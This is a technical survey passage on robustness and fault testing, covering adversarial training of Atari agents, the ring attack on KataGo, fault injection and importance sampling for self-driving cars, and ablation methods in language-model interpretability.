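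The likely reason is that the training covered only very small changes. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), the limit for SA-DDQN is 1/255 of each pixel's range, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Adding 20 to the brightness changes every pixel by 20 times that limit. Shifting the picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 times the limit, though a person would barely notice the shift.

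A guarantee limits the loss L(s, d) for every change d in U, the set of changes allowed in training, but not for changes outside U. Training can even increase the loss outside U, because nothing penalises the network for relying on features that are stable only inside U.

There is some evidence that adversarial training changes the kind of disturbance an agent is vulnerable to. Korkmaz (2021) computed the smallest changes that would switch an agent's action in three Atari games. These were mostly fine patterns that varied from pixel to pixel for normally trained agents, but broader and smoother patterns for adversarially trained ones. A uniform change in brightness is the extreme case of a smooth pattern. All of the changes were within the 1/255 limit, so adversarial training gave incomplete protection even within that limit.

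*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the sensitivity of adversarially trained agents varied much more from moment to moment in RoadRunner and Freeway. Such an agent could look stable on average but have brief periods of extreme fragility.

Robustness sometimes carries over to other kinds of disturbance. Kos and Song found that retraining a Pong agent on random noise also made it more resistant to optimised changes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) trained simulated robots against an adversary, then removed it and changed the robots' mass and friction, and the robots coped well. According to *ARB4WM* (2026), the adversary in this family of methods disturbs the physics of the simulation. A push from an adversary and an unexpected weight both change how a body moves, so it makes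 sense that practice with one helps with the other. Nearly invisible pixel noise has much less in common with a brighter picture.

Resistance to attacks can also be expensive. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports these average scores for a simulated running robot:

| Training | No disturbance | Uniform random noise | Most harmful attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
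| Normal | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| Adversarial | 5,881 | 5,798 | 3,584 |

Random noise reduces the normally trained robot's score by 42% and the adversarially trained robot's by 1%, but the normally trained robot still scores higher under noise. The adversarially trained robot scores higher only under attack. If every episode were either undisturbed or subject to the most harmful attack, adversarial training would give a higher average score only if more than about 58% of episodes were attacked. A robot in a locked laboratory will never be attacked that often, but one whose enemy can attack at will may be attacked constantly. The 58% figure is based only on score, so it would be the wrong threshold if a fall could injure someone.

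### How realistic the ordinary changes are

Korkmaz describes the six ordinary changes as natural but does not report how often they occur. An Atari emulator never tilts or dims its picture, so their true rate there is zero. A robot's camera encounters changes in brightness every day, but rarely as large as those tested here. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which turns everything darker than about 115 on a scale from 0 to 255 black. The paper describes such a change as imperceptible, which is hard to accept even if the change scores as slightly less visible on LPIPS than the optimised attack.

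The settings also differ widely between games, with β ranging from −275 to 40. Korkmaz probably chose them for their effect. If so, the test is partly adversarial, because it uses familiar kinds of change in amounts chosen to be harmful. To model realistic errors, researchers would need to measure how often a camera's picture brightens by 5, 20 or 40, and weight the losses by those frequencies.

More recent tests show that robustness to one ordinary change does not reliably predict robustness to another. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents that control a simulated robot hand from camera images. As the changes became more severe, an agent called PIE-G got only modestly worse with new colours and moving backgrounds, but much worse with a new camera angle. Another agent, SGQN, handled new camera angles better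 than the other changes. Some agents barely reacted to new colours and backgrounds because they were already performing badly, so a small drop in performance does not always indicate robustness. A low criticality score can mislead in the same way when an agent is about to lose anyway.

Agents can fail even when a change makes the game easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) trained three kinds of agent on standard Atari games and found that all three did worse, by varying amounts, on altered versions. One of them, C51, struggled in a version of Frostbite where the ice floes the player jumps across stand still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) deliberately uses such simplifications, on the grounds that an agent that has really learned the task should do at least as well on them. They are good tests of what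 an agent has learned, but they don't measure how often it will meet such changes in use.

### A Go champion with a hidden weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The adversary could query KataGo's network but could not read its weights.

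The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 *visits*, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateurs beat the adversary, however, because it generally plays badly.

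The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 99%. This estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to prevent the capture.

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a training partner since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited this flaw before. Anyone estimating the rate of such losses from those games would have put it near zero. That estimate would have been correct for those opponents, but it would not have predicted the losses to this one. Random disturbance would probably have missed the flaw too, because surrounding a ring takes a long series of coordinated moves.

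The attack is also realistic in one important respect, since the adversary makes only legal moves. Other researchers had made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, so that it appeared to have already chosen a poor move. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can force KataGo to make a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. An adversarial test can overstate danger if it gives the attacker powers that no real opponent has.

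### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate eventually fell to 0 out of 50 games. After further training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. One was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued since then. Another put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, training it each time against the latest adversary. For the last, they built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the flaw came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. They then trained new adversaries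 against each program:

| Defence | Type of attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | another ring | 65,536 | 42% |
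| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks all use rings, with variations that make little difference to a human defender. KataGo's developer added the gift attack and the December ring attack to its training in February 2024, but a larger, oblong ring still beat the May version.

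The defences did work against the attacks used in training. After nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier adversaries. But as with the Atari agents, the protection didn't extend far beyond the training examples, even though here the new examples look almost the same to a person.

The defences also made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, adds that the 65% win rate against the December version drops to 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds.

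Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But in other ways they should be easy to defend, because the opponent has few legal moves and the programs play far better than any human on average.

The flaw could also mislead anyone who uses a strong program to find fragile situations. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures the tension in a position by making extra moves and tracking changes in KataGo's predictions of who will own each part of the board. The results are very similar whether KataGo searches 20 or 200 positions, but a stable measure can still repeat the program's errors. An older version of KataGo would probably have rated a doomed ring of stones as calm, since it predicted a win until the last moment.

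### When people copy the attack

Errors found by an adversarial program can become realistic ones when people learn to cause them. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

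People can also carry out some of the newer attacks on the repaired programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a human win over the December 2023 version when it was limited to one visit. According to the website, the attack requires more precision when the program searches more.

The frequency of an error can therefore change suddenly. Before the attack became public, a realistic-error model built from KataGo's games would have given the ring almost no weight. Afterwards, any reasonably skilled player might try it. Online players later found new kinds of ring position by themselves, and KataGo's developer added these positions to the program's training.

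## Fault injection in self-driving software

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately make parts of a system fail or return wrong values to see whether the system stays safe. The method suits driving software because the same fault can be harmless on an empty road and deadly in front of a pedestrian. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) built DriveFI and tested it in simulated traffic on two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. A targeted search then identified 561 critical faults in under four hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard when the researchers injected them.

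These results largely support the conclusion that random faults can make a fragile system look safe. But the random and targeted runs used different kinds of fault, so not all of the gap between them is due to the search.

### Free distance minus stopping distance

DriveFI measures a car's safety at each moment by its *safety potential*:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it would travel before stopping under its hardest comfortable braking. The car counts as safe while δ is above zero both along the road and sideways. Lane edges count as obstacles.

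In one example, the car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 75 mph) when another vehicle moves into its lane and cuts δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time.

A rough calculation shows why timing matters. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance from 33.5 m/s is 33.5² / (2 × 5), or about 112 metres. Going 0.3 m/s faster adds 2 metres, which is the whole safety margin once the other vehicle has moved in. Before that, the car would have had to gain almost 3 m/s to become unsafe.

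### Predicting which faults are dangerous

Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of fault for the targeted search. Some force the throttle, brake or steering to its highest or lowest value, some double or halve a measured speed, and others make a detected obstacle disappear. Each fault lasts for one *scene*, meaning a single camera frame. A drive in Apollo has 2,400 scenes, so there are 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults per driving scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

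DriveFI avoids most of these simulations with a *Bayesian network*, a model of how each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. The links follow the structure of the driving software, in which perception feeds planning and planning feeds control. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of its inputs. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated drives, some normal and some with random faults. The search then works as follows:

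1. Simulate a drive without faults and record every variable at every scene.
2. Pick a scene and a fault, and set the affected variable to its faulty value. Cut its links to whatever normally determines it, and leave everything that the fault cannot influence at its recorded value.
3. Compute the car's most probable speed, heading and steering angle one scene later.
4. Work out the stopping distance from there, and subtract it from the free distance.
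5. If δ was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, add the fault to the list.

After going through every fault at every scene, the researchers simulated the faults on the list.

In normal driving, the software opens the throttle when the road is clear, so a high throttle usually goes along with safety. Cutting the links in step 2 prevents the serious mistake of applying that pattern to a fault that forces the throttle open regardless of the road.

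The simulations confirmed 82% of the predictions. A hazard occurred when the car came within 1 metre of the nearest obstacle ahead or drifted more than 0.8 metres from the middle of the lane. Accidents involving a pedestrian made up 95% of the hazards. The hazards came from only 68 of 7,200 scenes, typically when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. In a scenario with no other vehicle in the car's lane, the search found no critical faults.

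Jha and colleagues put the speed-up at 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. This is too high because it leaves out another 54 hours of simulation to check the list, but the 615 days also cover only one of the three scenarios searched. With both corrections, the speed-up is about 760 times.

### Why the random runs found nothing

After 5,000 runs with no hazards, the hazard rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or about one hazard in 1,700 runs, at 95% confidence. If each run has a probability p of causing a hazard, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the rate after n runs without a hazard.

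The random runs almost certainly drew from a milder set of faults than the one DriveFI searched. That search covered 295,200 faults, of which the 460 confirmed hazards are 0.16%. At that rate, 5,000 random draws would hit about eight hazards, and the chance of hitting none, as happened, would be roughly 1 in 2,400. The paper's introduction compares the 561 critical faults with a list of 98,400, which would give a rate of 0.57% and about 28 hits, but that list covers only one scenario.

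In 2,400 of the random runs, Jha and colleagues flipped random bits in the calculations of graphics processors, using only NVIDIA's software on simulated freeways. The targeted search ran only on Baidu's software in simulated cities. Only 1.9% of the bit flips changed the throttle, brake or steering, and the car recovered every time. About 7% more crashed or froze the software, which the researchers expect a backup system to handle. Other random runs put a random value into a random output of the software, which is usually a smaller error than forcing the output to its limit. The paper does not break down the 5,000 random runs by type.

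Jha and colleagues also injected the search's fault types at random scenes and again saw no hazard. This is the fairest comparison, but they don't report the number of runs. When they collected data for the Bayesian network, they injected each fault at 20 to 50 random scenes. A test of about that size would have had 820 to 2,050 runs and should have produced one to three hazards, so seeing none would not be very surprising.

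The published figures are enough for a rough split of the gap:

| How the tester picks a fault | Share of runs with a hazard |
|---|---|
| The random runs that took place | below 0.06% |
| Any of the 295,200 faults at random | 0.16% |
| A random fault type in one of the 68 critical scenes | 16.5% |
| The targeted search | 82% |

The difference in fault population accounts for a factor of at least 2.6, and the search for a factor of about 500. Within the search's factor, knowing when to inject a fault raises the hit rate about a hundredfold, and knowing which fault to inject raises it another fivefold. The middle two rows could be too low, since the search may have missed some hazards. In that case the search's factor would be somewhat smaller and the fault population's larger.

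The error budget, here the number of frames a fault lasts, also matters. The software recalculates everything from fresh sensor data several times a second, so it usually corrects an error that lasts one frame. Longer faults sometimes caused hazards even when injected at random times. In one run, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames, or about four seconds, and the car no longer had time to stop.

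### Faults that stay in memory

For faults that persist, the choice of fault can matter much more than the timing. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits at a time in the stored weights of the neural network behind OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They compared random bits with bits found by a search, and random moments with moments when the car was already close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane.

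Faults in random bits caused almost no more hazards than normal driving, whatever the timing. Faults in bits found by search led to an unsafe following distance in 31% of runs when injected at random moments and 42% when injected at chosen moments. They made the car leave its lane in 68% and 76% of runs, respectively.

Timing probably matters less here because a flipped weight stays wrong, so the fault is still present when a fragile moment arrives, whereas a one-frame fault has to coincide with that moment. Zhao and colleagues also drew their random moments from a 20-second window, which they picked because the car was then driving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

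As with DriveFI, the random runs and the search used different sets of faults. The random runs flipped only sign bits, while the search could also flip exponent bits, which can change a number by many orders of magnitude. This wider choice may explain some of the search's success.

The 76% has little bearing on accidental faults. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible two-bit flips in a production system, so a cosmic ray would almost never hit the pair that the search selected. The figure matters more for an attacker who can flip chosen bits in a car's memory. The random runs are more relevant to accidents. None of the 400 runs with flips at random moments ended in a collision, although by the 3/n rule the collision rate could still be as high as 0.75% per random flip.

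### From a targeted search to a crash rate

A passenger or regulator wants to know how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic, which a search's hit rate does not measure. Measuring it by driving the car takes far too long because crashes are rare. American drivers average one highway accident per 479,000 miles, or about 2.1 per million miles, according to *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021). A car that completes a million miles without an accident could still have a true rate of three per million, so a million miles is too few to show that it is as safe as a human driver.

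*Importance sampling* solves this by making dangerous events much more common in the test and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the real probability that the surrounding traffic behaves in a certain way x, and let q(x) be its probability in the test. Each crash counts not as 1 but as the ratio of the two:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all crashes in n tests

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous cut-in on 0.00001 of real trips. A tester raises this to 0.1 of test runs, and 5% of all runs end in a crash, always after the cut-in. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, so the corrected rate is 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005, or one crash in 200,000 trips. This is consistent with half of the cut-ins in the test leading to a crash, since half of 0.00001 is 0.000005. The tester would see about 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, while it would take about ten million trips in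 ordinary traffic to see the same number.

Feng, Yan and colleagues tested a self-driving car on a simulated highway. Every second, each surrounding vehicle changes lane or picks one of 31 levels of acceleration, with probabilities taken from recordings of human drivers. To decide where to intervene, the researchers multiply the probability that a driver would make a manoeuvre by the probability that it would cause a crash with the tested car. The sum of these products over all of a vehicle's possible manoeuvres is the realistic-error measure of fragility, except that another driver makes the error.

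At most one vehicle at a time departs from normal behaviour. Part of the time it still draws its manoeuvre from the distribution of human driving, and otherwise it favours manoeuvres that are both plausible and dangerous. The method changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the tested car. Danger is estimated with simple stand-in models of that car, because its software is usually secret. If the stand-ins are poor, the test needs more runs, but the weights still correct the final rate.

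Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, replaced the hand-built rule with a neural network trained only on critical moments. They also tested a real car, a Lincoln fitted with open-source driving software, which drove on empty test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. These are the numbers of tests needed to reach the same precision:

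| Tested car | Ordinary traffic | Adjusted traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulated car, 2021 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Second simulated car, 2021 | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| Simulated car, 2023 | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Real car on a highway track, 2023 | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track, 2023 | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

For the simulated car of 2023, the crash rate per test rose from 0.000000158 in ordinary traffic to 0.00321 in adjusted traffic. Without the correction, the raw rate would overstate the danger by a factor of 20,000. The speed-up is only about a tenth of that factor, because the crashes have very unequal weights and a precise average therefore requires more of them. By these figures, the adjusted test needed about 290 crashes to be as precise as 30 in ordinary traffic.

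Feng, Sun and colleagues compared the corrected rates with those from 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The rates agreed within the margin of error, both overall and for each type of crash. The researchers could not check the real car this way because 25 million tests are too many to drive on a track.

### What the correction needs

Importance sampling only works if the tester knows the real frequencies. If the example's dangerous cut-in happened on 1 in 10,000 trips, the true crash rate would be ten times the corrected estimate, and more test runs would not reveal the mistake.

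Even a large set of recordings provides little information about very rare manoeuvres. Feng, Yan and colleagues had 186 million data points from cars driving in daylight on dry highways, but only about 14,000 lane changes. They counted how often each manoeuvre occurred in each situation and treated any that never occurred as impossible. Yet by the 3/n rule, a manoeuvre missing from 14,000 recorded lane changes could still make up 0.02% of all lane changes, and a larger share in situations with fewer recordings. The test will never include such a manoeuvre, however dangerous it is. When Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates match the simulated traffic on average, which is a weaker claim than matching real roads.

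The adjusted traffic must also leave some chance of every real sequence of events that could end in a crash, and in practice that chance can't be too small. One version of the neural network collected its training data using its own current policy. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, probably because the network concentrated on a few ways of crashing and rarely tried the others.

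DriveFI's results can't be converted into a crash rate, because Jha and colleagues do not know how often a throttle command really jumps to its maximum for one frame. The traffic tests are limited instead by their coverage, which includes the behaviour of other drivers but not bad weather, faulty cameras or other problems with what the car perceives.

### Recent tests with assumed error rates

Fault-injection work from 2025 and 2026 covers some of these perception problems, but researchers still mostly choose the error rates themselves. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a busy road at an intersection without traffic lights, and corrupted the information passed from the perception system to the control system in about half of them. Missing a vehicle, seeing one that isn't there, having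 a blind region, receiving information late and seeing vehicles at the wrong angle all made collisions significantly more likely. Misjudging the distance of vehicles led to closer passes but not significantly more collisions.

The error probabilities ranged from 1% to 50%. The same probability can cause very different amounts of disturbance depending on whether errors are intermittent or permanent. For intermittent errors, the simulator draws anew every 14.5 milliseconds, so a 1% probability produces an error about every 1.5 seconds. For permanent errors, it draws once per run, so at 1% the car has perfect perception in 99 runs out of 100 and a constant fault in the other.

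The rate can also determine whether a situation looks fragile at all. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on the kind of small computer that a car would carry, connected it to a simulated road, and dropped some of the camera frames:

| Situation | Success with 1% of frames dropped | Success with 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 88.8% |
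| Overtaking | 97.1% | 54.6% |

If the camera loses 10% of its frames, the car fails at overtaking almost eight times as often as at following another vehicle, but at 1% there is little reason to treat the two differently. A developer would need to know how many frames real cameras lose before deciding whether overtaking needs extra protection.

Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model mainly to automate writing such tests. Its tests put the three situations in the same order at 10%, but the car succeeded at overtaking 62.3% of the time, so overtaking looked somewhat safer than it did in the hand-written tests. *FaultGene* takes the timing of the fault as part of its input, so an engineer still has to choose it. The same is true of a similar system described in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), which turns safety requirements into fault tests. For brief faults, timing may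 be the most valuable part to automate, because so much of DriveFI's advantage came from it.

Faults can also occur in a car's high-level instructions, above the level of steering and braking, much as a wrong tool response can mislead a language-model agent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupts these instructions in simulation, for example by making the car skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted area. DriveFI's safety potential would not detect such a fault, because a car can drive through a restricted area without coming close to anything.

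## Switching off parts of a language model

Researchers also inject faults inside a language model. They usually do this by *ablation*, which replaces the output of one part of the network with another value to see how much the network relied on that part. Most of these researchers want to explain how the model works, but ablation also perturbs it, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement value. In one small model, replacing nearly all of the parts' outputs with zeros left 33% of predictions unchanged, while replacing them with values computed on other texts left 3% unchanged.

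A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. For each token in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, and its layers add to this list one after another. The additions come from *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward blocks*, which each contain thousands of neurons. At the end, the model turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

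To switch a part off, a researcher has to choose what replaces its output, and every choice affects the rest of the model. Removing the output is the same as adding zeros, which later layers process like any other input. If the part never outputs zeros in normal use, the later layers were never trained to handle them.

### Five replacement values

Let h(x) be a part's normal output on input x. Let M(x) be the model's normal prediction and M(x, a) its prediction when the part outputs a instead. The harm from an ablation is the average difference between the two predictions:

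harm = E[loss(M(x, a), M(x))]

There are five common ways to choose a:

| Method | Replacement value a |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | E[h(x′)], the part's average output over many inputs x′ |
| Resample ablation | h(x′), its output on one other input x′, drawn at random |
| Optimal ablation | the constant a that minimises the harm |
| Gaussian noise | h(x) + z, where z is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ² |

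The first four remove everything that the part's output revealed about x. Gaussian noise removes only some of it.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm. They proved that it never does more harm than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zeros and means are constants, so the best constant is at least as good as either. Resampling draws a constant at random, and the average harm from random constants can't be lower than the harm from the best one.

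Gaussian noise is the closest of the five to the random model, with σ as its budget. Resampling is also random, but it draws from values that the part actually produces. Each value is therefore realistic on its own, but it comes from a different text and may contradict what the other parts are adding. A mean looks typical but may be a value that the part never outputs. Zero ablation applies one fixed fault, like forcing a car's throttle to its lowest setting, so it involves no distribution or search.

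Like the adversarial model, optimal ablation involves a search, but for the value of a that does the least harm rather than the most. Its result is therefore the minimum harm that switching off the part can cause.

None of the five is a model of realistic errors. Hardware faults such as flipped bits can corrupt a single part, but when a language model makes an ordinary mistake, all its parts are running as usual.

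### Missing information and false information

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do harm by deleting information that the model needed or by inserting false information, which they call spoofing. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, correctly continues "Mary and John went to a shop, and Mary gave an apple to" with "John". If one attention head records which name has appeared twice, replacing its output deletes that information. A replacement taken from a sentence about Anna and Tom may also insert a false clue.

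Only the harm from deletion shows how much the model relied on the head. Optimal ablation, which substitutes the best constant, deletes just as much information as the other replacements, so any harm they cause beyond that level must come from spoofing, which gives the model false information. Li and Janson measured this for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small on sentences of this kind. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the harm from the three older methods came from false information, and they greatly overstate how much the model relies on a typical part.

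The choice of ablation method also affects which parts look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of the parts with the ranking from a more careful method, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. Zero ablation agreed least with this reference, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

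Gaussian noise can also make it harder to see which layers matter. To find where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts, earlier researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restored the original output of a few layers at a time. The best group of five attention layers recovered 20% of the probability of the right answer at the end of the sentence. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise, the best group recovered 43%. Groups in the middle of the network recovered 7% on average with noise and 2% with the constant, so the constant separated the layers much more clearly.

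Replacing the output of part of a model with zero can do either less or more damage than replacing it with its mean. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) switched off growing numbers of units in image classifiers and found that zeros did significantly less damage than means. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed parts of GPT-2 Small one by one while trying to preserve its ability to complete acronyms. They could shrink the model by only about 20% with zeros before its accuracy collapsed, but with means they shrank it by 33% and kept 100% accuracy. That smaller model kept all the feed-forward blocks but only two of the 144 attention heads.

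Whether zero or the mean is the better replacement probably depends on what a part normally outputs. A neuron that outputs 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs, so zero is the more natural replacement. The image classifiers used neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative, which may explain why zeros did less damage there.

Setting a part to zero can also disrupt a model more than replacing it with its mean. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained several small language models and found four attention channels in one of them with nearly constant values, between 115 and 143 in size. A channel is a single number inside a head's output, and one that barely varies carries almost no information about the text. Replacing its value with the mean would change almost nothing, but setting it to zero would remove a large constant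 that later layers have adapted to. García-Carrasco and colleagues similarly explain their own result by arguing that zeros are more likely to push later parts outside their normal range.

### Removing a few parts or keeping only a few

The replacement value matters much less when researchers remove only the parts that contribute most to a prediction. Oskin showed this on a model with the same design as GPT-2 Small, divided into 46,080 components, each a single neuron or attention channel. The method adds up how much each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted token, and identifies a small set that carries the prediction. Oskin then ran two tests on the identified components:

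| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identified components: share of predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the identified components: share of predictions that stay the same | 33% | 5% | 3% |

A high figure in the top row means that the model needs these components, and a high figure in the bottom row would mean that they are enough by themselves. All three methods support the claim that the model needs them, but the bottom-row figure from zero ablation is eleven times as high as the one from resampling.

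This happens because most components work against each other. In this model, for every 21 units of push towards the predicted token, there are typically 20 against it. Replacing all components except the identified ones with zeros removes this opposition, so the few that remain can produce the prediction on their own. Means and resampled values leave some opposition in place, and resampled values also bring in the model's computation on a different text. Removing the identified components instead avoids this problem, because their large contributions disappear whichever value replaces them.

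A related test supports this explanation. When Oskin zeroed every component at a position, the model still produced the same token on 12% of predictions. A method that can give the right answer with every component zeroed can easily overstate the importance of the components a researcher keeps.

Small sets of components can still be enough if the researcher searches for them directly. Oskin searched by checking each candidate set against the model's answer, and found sets with a median of eight components that reproduced a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. Eight random components did so for none of 115 predictions. In a separate test, a search needed 16 components with zeros elsewhere and 18 when a fitted formula supplied each layer's usual output. The similar counts are reassuring, but the formula uses information about the current text, unlike a mean or a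 resampled value, so the test doesn't show whether these sets would still work with those stricter replacements.

Removing part of a network can understate what that part contributed, because the rest of the network partly compensates. When Oskin removed the parts that contributed most to the predicted token's score, the score fell by only 42% to 50% of what they had been adding. A small drop can therefore mean either that the removed part contributed little or that other parts compensated for its loss.

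Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked whether choosing zero or mean ablation affected their conclusions about *circuits*, the small sets of parts that are supposed to carry out a task. They studied five models with up to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. The accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and blocks, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of neurons, depending on how they chose the neurons. All their conclusions held under both methods. This fits Oskin's top row, since Li and Subramani also removed the important parts and left the rest alone.

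How they picked the parts mattered much more than whether they replaced them with zeros or means. They compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of parts of the same number and type. When one scoring method picked the heads and blocks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the random set did, and the difference was 56% of the original accuracy. With another scoring method, the difference was only 11%. Using means instead of zeros raised each figure by just three percentage points. Someone who used only the weaker scoring method could conclude that the models barely depended on any particular parts, which is the usual risk of a weak search.

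The replacement value also matters when researchers keep a small circuit and replace everything else. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits with 1,000 connections between parts of GPT-2 Small. The harm under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. The method also affected how they judged a circuit that other researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size reduced the harm by only 29%, so the hand-found circuit looked nearly as good as possible. Under the other methods they compared, even smaller circuits reduced the harm by about 85%, which made the hand-found circuit look poor.

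### Important parts and fragile states

Most ablation studies measure how important a part of the model is on average over many inputs, while fragility concerns a single state. In a table of losses L(s, d), with a row for each state s and a column for each part d that could be switched off, a part's importance is the average of its column, and a state's fragility is the average or maximum of its row.

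A part's average importance can differ greatly from its importance in a particular state. Suppose switching off one part causes a loss of 100 in one state out of 1,000 and no loss in the others. Its average importance is 0.1. Another part, which causes a loss of 1 in every state when switched off, has an average importance of 1, ten times as high. But in the one state where the first part matters, switching it off causes a hundred times the loss of switching off the second.

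Li and Subramani found something like this in the model Gemma 2 2B, using sentences similar to the one about Mary and John. They switched off *features*, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network extracts from the model, by setting them to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they switched off the 256 features that mattered in at least half of the sentences. When they switched off the most important features for each sentence, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

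The contrast is partly due to the sizes of the two sets, since each sentence's own list contained at least 1,000 features. But the results for neurons also suggest that averages are a poor guide to single states. Of the neurons that mattered for one input, typically only about 4% also mattered for at least half the inputs in the same task. For whole heads and blocks, the figure was 78% or 89%, depending on the scoring method.

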